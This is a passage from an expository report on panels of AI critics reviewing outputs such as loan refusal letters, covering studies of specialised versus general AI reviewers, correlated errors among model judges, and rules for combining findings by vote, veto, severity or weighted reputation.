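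| Arrangement | Cost per paper | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General critic, one call | $0.08 | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| General skeptic with debate and Panel Review | $0.48 | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Five skeptics with debate | $2.15 | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Five skeptics with debate and Panel Review | $2.40 | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The paper presents the 7.6% as evidence for specialisation, since coverage fell sharply when one general skeptic replaced the five specialised ones. But each skeptic can report at most three concerns, its original one and two more specific ones, so the general skeptic could report only three, while the full system could report fifteen. Five general skeptics, each with its own debate, would have been a fairer comparison.

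The single call is a more serious alternative to the full system. Its prompt named all five categories and asked for up to ten weaknesses, and its coverage was only 3.5 points lower than the full system's at one-thirtieth of the cost. The researchers argue that if spending alone explained their results, this cheap critic would already match the full system. That doesn't follow, because they didn't test the cheap critic at the full system's cost of $2.40. Thirty runs with pooled and filtered findings might have covered more than the five skeptics did, or might have repeated the same ten complaints.

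Precision, the share of a system's reports that are correct, is better evidence for specialisation because it doesn't rise automatically when the system reports more. With the same debate and Panel Review, precision was 24.0% for the general skeptic and 40.3% for the specialised skeptics.

The researchers also removed one skeptic at a time. Coverage fell by 7.6 points without the methodology skeptic, 5.9 without scope, 3.3 without theory, 2.4 without reproducibility and 1.8 without fairness. They conclude that every role contributes. But removing a skeptic also removes a fifth of the reading, so coverage would probably fall even if all five had the same general instructions.

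Only 0.9% of the reference weaknesses concern fairness, so a strictly divided panel should lose at most about 0.9 points without its fairness skeptic. This panel lost twice that, because most of what the skeptic usefully found had little to do with fairness. Of its concerns that matched the list, 37.5% matched a weakness of scope, 25% one of methodology and 12.5% one of theory. The skeptics also partly duplicated each other, and the panel gained from this overlap. The five losses add up to 21 of the 36.1 points, which suggests that more than one skeptic could find much of the rest.

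Fairness concerns made up 18.5% of the system's output. The researchers see this as a correction to human reviewers, who seldom raise the subject. One would also expect it from a critic whose only job is to find unfairness. The list can't show which explanation is right, because a fairness concern that no reviewer raised counts as unmatched whether or not it is real.

Panel Review changed 43.8% of the 908 concerns that reached it. It merged 18.8% because they belonged to more than one category, lowered the severity of 17.1%, moved 7.7% to a different category and rejected two. Specialists working alone evidently overlap, and may overrate the severity of faults in their own category.

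In a separate count of matched weaknesses, the five skeptics found 12 that the single general call missed, and the general call found 8 that the skeptics missed. A bank using both would find more than it would with either alone, although two runs of the same critic would also differ somewhat.

### Papers with deliberate errors

Inserting errors avoids the problem of the incomplete list, because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors misrepresented a cited paper, some were wrong numbers or faulty mathematics, and the rest were general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the body. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Each reviewer also read a copy of every paper without the inserted errors.

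A group of three models decided which errors each review had caught. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted an error as caught and the researcher disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

The researchers' system, Skepthical, has a citation critic that reads the cited papers, a mathematics critic that uses computer-algebra software, and a numbers critic that runs code. A fourth part uses several models to read the whole paper for general problems. The researchers compared Skepthical with single models given one of three prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee report, a 471-word prompt naming the four kinds of error, or a prompt of almost 6,000 words containing nearly all of Skepthical's instructions. The table shows GPT-5.5, the strongest of the single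 models. *False flags* are the share of a reviewer's flags on clean copies that were clearly false, whereas the false-alarm rate counts papers rather than flags.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: detection | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: detection | Machine learning: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
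| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

Skepthical was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 with the full instructions in astrophysics, but behind it in machine learning by a margin that could be chance. The short prompt came within two points of Skepthical in both fields, so one model told which four kinds of error to look for detected about as many as the specialised system. Skepthical cost $2.41 per astrophysics paper, against an average of $0.55 for a single model with the full instructions, and it uses models from three companies. The researchers did not test an equally expensive group of general critics, and they say they can't credit the gains to Skepthical's design alone.

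Skepthical's main advantage appears to be its low rate of false flags, but the test may have made that rate look lower than it is. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether a mathematical flag on a clean copy was false. That module is likely to confirm Skepthical's flags, and mathematical flags accounted for half of all false ones.

In the astrophysics reviews, Skepthical's citation critic found 11 of the 21 citation errors that the system caught, its numbers critic found 27 of the 36 numerical errors, and its mathematics critic found 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. The models that read the whole paper found most of the other mathematical errors. When the citation and numbers critics missed an error, it was usually because they had not selected the relevant sentence for checking.

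The formula for divided panels can be applied roughly to these counts. Skepthical caught 125 of 177 astrophysics errors. If only the matching specialist could have reported each specialised error, and the general readers had reported only the 37 general problems, it would have caught 82, or 46%. That is well below the 60.5% that GPT-5.5 found with a one-sentence prompt. The estimate relies on a single pass by Claude to trace the source of each detection, and the specialists might have worked differently without general readers beside them. Even so, many of the system's detections came from critics who looked beyond a single specialty.

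The citation critic is the best argument for specialisation. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of citation errors, and no other reviewer in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. Skepthical was required to open the cited papers. Claude Code, a coding agent with access to the same online archive and nearly the same instructions, never opened one. In machine learning this advantage disappeared, probably because the models already knew much of the literature. So a specialist helps when it is required to make a check that a general critic would skip and that the model can't do from memory.

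The prompt results are also some evidence that attention is limited, at least in weaker reviewers. With the 471-word prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection of mathematical errors in astrophysics rose from 2.4% to 40.5%, while its detection of general problems fell from 26.7% to 11.1%. GPT-5.5 improved on both. Naming some kinds of fault can make a weaker critic find fewer of the others. This supports giving such a critic a narrow brief, but faults that no brief names may then be missed.

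A panel can assign each critic a different part of a document instead of a different kind of fault. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a review system that gives the main text and the appendix of a paper to different agents, and another agent combines their findings into a review. The researchers tested review systems on 1,164 contradictions inserted into 257 papers, and they credit their own system's high detection rate to both the underlying model and the design. Human readers checked 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. A critic may notice such a passage because it reads badly, so tests with inserted errors can overstate how well critics find natural ones.

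*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of AI reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Zubeldia and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier work, report that the pilot's evaluation compared different system designs but did not measure false alarms on clean papers. Without that figure, a higher detection rate might only mean that one design flags more.

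### Human inspectors with assigned perspectives

Software engineers tried the same idea with human reviewers in the 1990s. In *perspective-based reading*, each inspector reads a document as one of its future users would, for example as the tester or the designer of the software it describes. Basili and colleagues tested this method in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). Professional developers at a NASA software laboratory read requirements documents both this way and by their usual method. Where the difference was statistically significant, perspective-based reading did better, and it helped more on generic documents than on NASA's own.

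That result doesn't show that the perspectives find different defects. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested this directly in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000). They divided 30 graduate students equally among the perspectives of user, tester and designer. Each group had a task to do while reading, such as writing use cases or working out test inputs. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. Their simulation indicated that 30 readers were enough to reveal fairly small differences.

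The two experiments suggest that perspective-based reading may work because it gives inspectors a task to perform on the document, whatever their perspective. The citation critic in Skepthical may have succeeded for a similar reason. The findings may not apply to AI critics in general, though, because people and language models fail in different ways, and a tester and a designer reading the same requirements have more in common than a risk critic and a fairness critic.

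### What this means for risk, compliance and fairness

None of these experiments puts risk, compliance and fairness critics on one panel. The closest is *Tree-of-Concerns*, whose fairness skeptic reads research papers and cannot compare how different people are treated.

The citation results suggest that a compliance critic would benefit most from a separate brief, because it has to look up the current rules, while a general critic might recall outdated versions from memory. A fairness critic benefits if its brief includes the comparisons it needs. Without them, a narrow brief mostly encourages it to report something. The case for a separate pass is weakest for the risk critic, which works largely from the same file as a general critic, although a separate pass can force it to redo the calculations.

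A bank could use its own drafts to test whether dividing the review finds more faults. It would insert known risk, compliance and fairness faults into some drafts, along with faults that no reviewer's brief covers, and mix these drafts with sound ones. It would then compare three specialists with three general passes at the same cost, and with a single general pass whose brief names all three areas. Every arrangement should have the same documents and tools, or the test will measure access to evidence instead of specialisation.

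The test needs more faults of each kind than most published tests include. If two arrangements disagree on 30% of the faults, the bank needs about 230 inserted faults for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share found, at the usual 5% significance level. With 45 faults, roughly the number that Zubeldia and colleagues inserted for each kind of error in each field, the difference would have to be about 22 points for the same chance of detection.

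## How far critics make the same mistakes

A second critic is worth adding only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Like three general passes, three critics that each catch 60% of faults would together catch 94% if they missed faults independently, but fewer if some faults were hard for all of them. For example, if each critic catches 95% of the easier half of the faults and 25% of the harder half, each still catches 60% overall, but the three together catch 79%.

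There may also be faults that none of the critics can detect. Suppose these make up a quarter of all faults, perhaps because the evidence is in a document that no critic receives, and that each critic catches 80% of the rest. Each critic again catches 60% of all faults, but the three together catch only 74%.

| How the critics miss faults | One critic | Three critics | Nine critics |
|---|---|---|---|
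| Independently | 60% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Half the faults easy, half hard | 60% | 79% | 96% |
| A quarter of the faults invisible to all | 60% | 74% | 75% |

Adding critics gradually catches more of the faults that are hard to spot, because each critic is another chance to find them, but it never catches faults that none of them can detect. A bank that tests its critics one at a time can't tell these two kinds of fault apart.

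### Error correlation and effective votes

If two critics each miss a share $m$ of the faults, and both miss a share $b$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\phi = \frac{b - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

The correlation is 0 when two critics miss the same faults only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. In the example with easy and hard faults, $m$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.2825 (half of 0.05² plus half of 0.75²), so the correlation is 0.51.

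For a panel of $k$ critics with a mean correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between pairs, the effective number of votes is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

With a mean correlation of 0.391, three critics count as about 1.7 independent votes (3/1.782), and nine count as about 2.2 (9/4.128). At that correlation, the total would stay below about 2.6 (1/0.391) however many critics joined the panel.

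The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. It describes how much averaging reduces error, so it is better suited to a panel that votes or averages scores than to one that pools its findings. The blind-spot example has a correlation of 0.50, almost the same as the hard-fault example, and nine critics are worth about 1.8 votes in both. But together they catch 75% of the faults in the blind-spot example and 96% in the hard-fault example. A bank that pools findings should therefore measure the share of faults that every critic misses.

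### Nine judges answering the same question

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 by testing nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

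The nine models provided 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language problems and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Each set had 1,000 items.

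| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

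The panel beat its best member only in the main test, by two items in 1,000. This comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. Picking one of the nine judges at random would have given the right answer 67.5% of the time on average in the main test, so the panel does protect against picking a poor judge.

Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the main result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across the four tests, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the models' answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

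Unanimity is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. In the main test, the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge dissented. *ReviewMap* (2026), which uses models to label comments in peer reviews, shows a similar pattern. Three models gave the same label to 401 of 470 comments, and 17 of those labels (4%) differed from the human one. On the 69 comments where the models split, 30 labels (43%) differed from the human one. Sending only split decisions to a person would catch most of the errors in *ReviewMap* but miss more than a third.

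Researchers disagree about how much of this correlation is simply due to difficulty. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and the mean correlation fell to 0.06, so ambiguity explains little of it. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found nearly the opposite with 27,842 test items. The median agreement between models, beyond chance, was 0.498 before adjusting for each item's difficulty, and the median correlation left afterwards was about zero.

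An adjustment like Zinner's estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so it counts an item as difficult when most models get it wrong for some shared reason. Kohli's relies on disagreement between people, but an item can be clear to people and still hard for models. A missed fault costs a bank the same whether it was hard to find or fell in a blind spot the critics share, but adding more critics helps only in the first case.

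The main limit of Kohli's study for anyone considering specialised critics is that all nine judges answered the same question. Kohli also reworded the prompt for all nine at once, so the study can't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt. Kohli says personas might change the correlation. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones.

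### AI reviewers of research papers

Reviewing a research paper is closer to a critic's work than choosing among three labels is, because the reviewer has to find the faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers had the same tools and could each raise at most five criticisms per paper.

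The researchers paired criticisms from two different reviewers and counted a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers and 5% from one human and one AI reviewer. The researchers used a model to identify matches and corrected the percentages for its error rate.

Some of the gap between 21% and 3% comes from review length. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviews 4.2, and at the same rate of repetition, shorter lists produce a higher share of matching pairs. One human reviewer's list covered about 26% of another's criticisms. If AI reviewers had repeated each other at that rate, roughly 6% of their pairs would have matched, less than a third of the actual 21%.

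Adding a second and third AI reviewer helped, but less than it would have if the reviewers had been independent. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms and three together raised 46%, compared with the 61% expected if they were independent. For the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, highly significant and well supported, one AI reviewer raised 36% and three raised 59%, compared with an expected 74%.

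About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not raised by any human reviewer. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that a human also raised. Slightly fewer of the AI-only criticisms than of the shared ones were highly significant. People and models evidently miss different things, so adding a person to a panel of AI critics may help more than adding another model.

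*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) tested larger panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their pooled findings also missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

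The panel of eight models misses a third or more of the weaknesses, but it recovers more of them than a second human reviewer would. In the *Nature* study, one human reviewer missed about three quarters of another's criticisms. The panel still does much worse than eight independent models could. If each model independently raised 27% of the weaknesses, as in the *Nature* study, together they would miss only 8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and different ways of matching criticisms.

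*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that letting the models read each other's reviews moved their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a further experiment, nine models made the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. The conference had used the same human reviews to make its decisions, which weakens this comparison. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

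Pooling critics' findings works better on planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), general-purpose models together caught 91 of 100 errors planted in papers, and adding dedicated reviewing services raised the total to 93. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural weaknesses. The more successful systems also tended to raise more issues, so a pooled list may contain many false ones.

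Real conference reviews are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) counted the problems that two reviews of the same paper share, as a percentage of the shorter list. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But a third review for the 2027 conference added 5.5 problems that the first two had not raised, out of the 7.3 in an average review. Gusev did not check whether those problems were real.

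### Critics that run on different models

The easiest way to vary a panel is to give the same brief to models from different companies. The evidence that this makes their errors more independent is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when their providers and architectures differed.

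So as critics improve, a second one may add less. Critics also tend to share false alarms, and two that raise the same one will seem to confirm each other.

Kohli's nine judges were correlated even when they came from different companies. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the most similar of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were worth 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine were worth.

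*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would raise a panel of three from 1.7 effective votes to 2.0. The measurements come from probes, small classifiers that make a judgement from a model's internal activity, so the figures may not apply exactly to written findings.

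*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 300 factual claims, using the same evidence for each. Its measure of *error consistency* is 0 when two models are wrong on the same claims only as often as expected from their accuracies, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same claims.

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
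| Qwen 9B and the majority of five further runs of Qwen 9B | 0.83 |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 |

Qwen 27B resembled a model from another company more than it resembled the smaller Qwen 9B. Both larger models tended to withhold a verdict, whereas Qwen 9B gave one on less evidence. The pair with the lowest consistency is not a good choice, because Nemotron was right on only 99 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for Qwen 9B, and a poor critic can easily make different mistakes from a good one.

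In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlation between pairs of models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. These differences in scores don't show that the models found different faults, because two reviewers can notice the same weaknesses and still disagree about how much they matter.

### One model with different briefs

Proposals for risk, compliance and fairness critics usually give each critic a different brief, often using the same underlying model for all of them. There is much less evidence about varying the briefs than about mixing models, and most of it comes from critics that answered the same question with differently worded prompts.

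*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes such a test. The judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers. Two judges with the same model and different prompts, or the same prompt and different models, agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results. Panels that took half their votes from each judge did no better, within the margin of error, than panels that took every vote from the same judge. In the earlier experiment with 20 verifiers that checked different aspects of an answer, the full set also did no better than one good verifier repeated.

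Changing the model's task seems to have more effect than only rewording the prompt. Pavlíček and colleagues compared each Qwen model as a direct judge with the same model in a procedure they call a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, one role quotes evidence for or against the claim, another looks for counter-evidence, and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to support. The error consistency between the direct judge and the Tribunal was 0.65 for Qwen 9B and 0.43 for Qwen 27B, both below the 0.83 between repeated runs of Qwen 9B.

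This is the best evidence in these experiments that one model can make different mistakes under different instructions, but it is weak. The researchers could compare errors only on claims where the Tribunal reached a verdict, about half the total. The Tribunal's roles also divide the work of checking one claim, while risk, compliance and fairness critics look for different kinds of fault. The difference in mistakes also didn't make the small model more accurate than repeated runs did. Letting the Tribunal overrule the Qwen 9B judge gave 195 correct verdicts, against 196 from a vote of five ordinary runs using similar resources.

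When only one critic on a panel checks for each type of fault, correlation between the critics' errors doesn't affect the share of faults found. It does affect how many faulty outputs get through with no fault flagged. Suppose several refusal letters each have one compliance fault and one fairness fault, and each critic catches 60% of the faults in its area. If the critics' misses are independent, at least one critic flags 84% of the letters on average. If they always miss faults in the same letters, that drops to 60%.

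A panel gets a second chance to catch each fault only if critics may report faults outside their own briefs. The skeptics in *Tree-of-Concerns* often did this. *Tree-of-Concerns* did not compare them with five skeptics who shared one general brief, so it is unknown whether the specialised skeptics' misses were less correlated.

### Shared documents and tools

Critics that run on different models can still make the same mistakes if they depend on the same faulty input. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) studied four models that searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. To save reading time, software first selected passages that looked relevant, and all four models read the same selection.

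When the four models agreed that a report contained no such limit, they were wrong about 5% of the time. Gun estimated this by having two stronger models read a sample of reports in full and settling their disagreements by hand. All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that stated one.

Gun then traced 16 of these shared misses to their causes:

- In eight, the prompt did not ask for that type of clause.
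- In five, the clause was outside the selected passages.
- In two, the limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models had found the limit, but a page break interrupted the sentence they quoted, so the software failed to match the quotation and discarded the finding.

None of the 16 misses occurred because the models overlooked a clause they had been asked to find. Replacing any of the models with another company's would probably have changed nothing. A wider brief would have helped with half the misses, and access to the full report with about a third.

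Disagreement between critics does not reveal an error that affects them equally. When Gun changed one shared rule so that loan contracts attached to a report also counted, the share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested shared input more directly. Eight AI systems tried to repair corrupted records. In one arrangement, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record. In the other, each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with the same one, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. This fits Gun's finding but is only suggestive, because the study did not meet its own criteria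 for a confirmed result.

The misread payslip in the loan example is a fault of this type, and running the three critics on different models would not expose it. Giving one critic the payslip itself would do more to catch the error than changing that critic's brief or model. However, critics that each see only part of the file may flag things that the rest of it explains, so it is safer to give at least one critic the complete file than to divide the documents among them.

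Tools should help for the same reason, because a critic that looks up a rule or reruns a calculation no longer depends on what the model remembers. None of these experiments measured how tools change the correlation between critics. In the *Nature* study, the AI reviewers could open the authors' code, and several scientists praised criticisms that came from doing so. One said human reviewers seldom have time to do this. Because all the AI reviewers could open the code, this can help explain why they differed from people, but not why they differed from each other.

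A bank that tests its critics with inserted faults can also measure how often they miss the same ones. Suppose three critics miss 30%, 40% and 50% of 200 inserted faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 12 of the same faults (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 200). If all three miss the same 40, the bank should trace each of those to its cause, as Gun did. If the evidence was missing from the file, a critic needs another document. If no critic's brief mentioned the fault, one of the briefs needs a new instruction. If the fault was clearly visible and a brief covered it, the bank has reason to try a different model or a person.

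## Combining findings by vote, veto, weight or priority

However many faults the panel finds in a letter, the bank must make one decision: send it, correct it or pass it to a person. In the simplest methods, each critic reports once without consulting the others, and the judge applies a fixed rule to the reports.

For the loan refusal, the judge receives three correct findings: the missing range from the risk critic, the missing notice of reasons from the compliance critic, and the postcode from the fairness critic. Suppose the fairness critic has also resubmitted the application with a different one and confirmed that the postcode decided the case.

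### Majority vote

Under a majority vote, the judge keeps a finding only if more than half of the critics report it. Only one critic reported each of the three findings, so the judge drops them all and the letter goes out. If the critics voted on the letter as a whole, they would reject it unanimously, but only because it contains one fault of each kind. Once someone corrects the range and the notice, the letter passes by two votes to one, even though the score still uses the postcode.

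Majority voting suits a redundant panel, whose members all look for the same faults. Suppose each of three critics catches 70% of the faults it can detect and wrongly flags 5% of the outputs that contain none of them. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Flags a fault that all three can see | Flags a fault that only one can see | Flags a sound output |
|---|---|---|---|
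| Majority of three | 78% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 73% | 14.3% |

On a redundant panel, a majority vote does better than a single critic on both counts, although the gain is smaller when critics share mistakes. On a divided panel, a majority vote flags 7% of faulty outputs, mostly because a second critic happens to raise a false alarm about something else.

The vote wrongly treats silence as approval. The risk critic doesn't assess whether a letter contains the right notice, yet its silence counts against the compliance critic's finding. The verifier that checked unit conversions failed in the same way when it approved a wrong answer to a problem without units. Critics with nothing to check can instead answer "not applicable", and the judge can leave them out of the count. In the postcode case, that leaves only the fairness critic, so its verdict decides the result.

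A bank can still get a majority vote's protection against false alarms by running three critics on each brief. The judge takes a majority vote within each brief and acts on any finding that wins that vote. Under the same assumptions, this flags 78% of faults and about 2% of sound outputs, but it takes nine reviews instead of three.

### Veto

With a *veto*, one critic's finding is enough to stop an output. This suits a panel whose critics check different things, because a correct risk estimate does not excuse an unlawful letter. All three findings about the loan refusal still count.

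If any one critic can veto an output, a false alarm from any of them blocks a sound output. If each critic wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, independently of the others, three critics together flag 14.3% ($1 - 0.95^3$) and ten flag 40%. To keep the panel's rate at 5%, each critic could wrongly flag only 1.7% of sound outputs on a panel of three, or 0.5% on a panel of ten.

Most outputs are usually sound, so these percentages amount to large numbers of outputs. The table compares one critic with a three-critic veto on 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. The panel has an assumed catch rate of 90%, because critics tend to miss some of the same faults.

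| | One critic | Three-critic veto |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% |
| Faulty outputs caught | 140 | 180 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 490 | about 1,400 |
| Precision | 22% | 11% |

The veto catches 40 more faulty outputs and raises about 908 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra catch. Under the invented costs used earlier, each false alarm costs 3: 1 for checking the finding and 2 for the damage it does. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if each extra catch is worth at least 69. A bank might put that value on stopping an unlawful refusal, but hardly on catching a missing date.

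### Severity thresholds

A *severity threshold* lets critics veto an output only for serious faults. Kulpa and Wojarnik's Moderator applies one to loan recommendations. If each of the three critics grades only a fifth of its false alarms as high severity, the share of sound outputs that the panel blocks falls from 14.3% to 3%. However, any real fault that a critic grades too low also gets through.

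The grades must mean the same thing under every brief. A critic's own grade may be unreliable, since specialists can overrate faults in their own area, as the skeptics in *Tree-of-Concerns* seemed to do. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trains models on written criteria, ties its top grade to a consequence: a criterion is essential if omitting it "invalidates the response". Lower grades are for points that strongly affect quality and for optional extras.

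A bank could rate a finding high if the fault makes the letter unlawful or could change the decision. All three faults in the loan refusal would then be rated high. The letter lacks a notice that the law requires, the expected loss might be under the bank's limit, and the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode.

### Weights from past reliability

A weighted rule gives more influence to critics that have been reliable before. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that writes molecular simulation programs to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a larger one. Testing a program on one molecule takes about two hours on a graphics processor, so a panel reviews each program before the run as well as afterwards.

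The panel has three specialists with fixed jurisdictions. One covers the force field, which is the set of equations for the forces between atoms. Another covers sampling, or how the simulation explores the molecules' possible arrangements, and the third covers the analysis that turns the results into a binding energy. Each votes pass, uncertain or fail, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and states its confidence. The specialists may revise their votes after seeing one another's, but the formula for combining the final votes would work without that exchange:

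$$S = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i \kappa_i s_i}{\sum_i \rho_i \kappa_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is a specialist's vote, $\kappa_i$ its confidence and $\rho_i$ its reputation. The panel passes the program if $S$ is at least 0.7, fails it if $S$ is at most 0.3, and otherwise calls it uncertain. A specialist's reputation is $(1+a)/(2+n)$, where $n$ is its number of trials and $a$ is the number in which its vote before the run agreed with the panel's verdict after it, so a new specialist starts at one half.

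Suppose a loan letter's only remaining fault is the postcode, so the risk and compliance critics pass it and the fairness critic fails it. With equal reputations and confidence, $S$ is 0.67 and the verdict is uncertain. But suppose that, over two earlier letters, the risk and compliance critics agreed with the panel both times and the fairness critic only once. Their reputations are then 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so $S$ rises to 0.75 and the letter passes. To fail the letter on its own, the fairness critic would need nearly five times the weight of each of the others.

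The way the system calculates reputation makes this worse for a divided panel. A force-field specialist that correctly passes its own part of a program loses reputation if the panel later fails the program because of its sampling. A specialist that alone notices a real fault also loses reputation if the panel outvotes it. In MDForge, the simulation results give the later verdict some independent basis. A bank has no such check on its fairness critic, because no later event shows that a refusal was unfair.

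The measured benefit of reputations was small. Wang and colleagues scored each program by how well it ranked ten molecules, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Over five trials, the average was 0.40 with reputations and 0.33 with equal weights. With reputations, fewer than two more of the 45 pairs of molecules were in the right order, and results varied by more than that between trials. Removing the panel seemed to have a larger effect, since the correlation for the selected program fell from 0.56 to 0.33, but this result also comes from only ten molecules.

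MDForge limits the damage that a low weight can do, because the panel only gives advice. Only objective signals, such as a failed code check or a simulation that runs out of time, can block a run. The agent that writes the programs receives every specialist's concerns, with those of the most reputable specialists first. A bank could likewise use weights to decide which findings a busy reviewer reads first, without discarding any.

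Weights can also be learned from human judgements. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* proposes learning how to combine several judges, each with its own rubric, so that the result matches people's preferences. But if fairness faults are rare in the examples, the learned rule is likely to give a fairness critic little weight. Weights also do not remove mistakes that the judges share, as Kohli found with the nine judges.

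### Vetoes in layers

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis in which a result has to get past several critics, each with a veto in its own area. The researchers work for Isotopes AI, which built the system.

1. A planner writes a plan that states what a successful result must contain, and the user approves it.
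2. Other agents write and run the code. A code critic and a chart critic check the work, using models from a different company than the writers' models. If either rejects it, the writers try again under the same plan.
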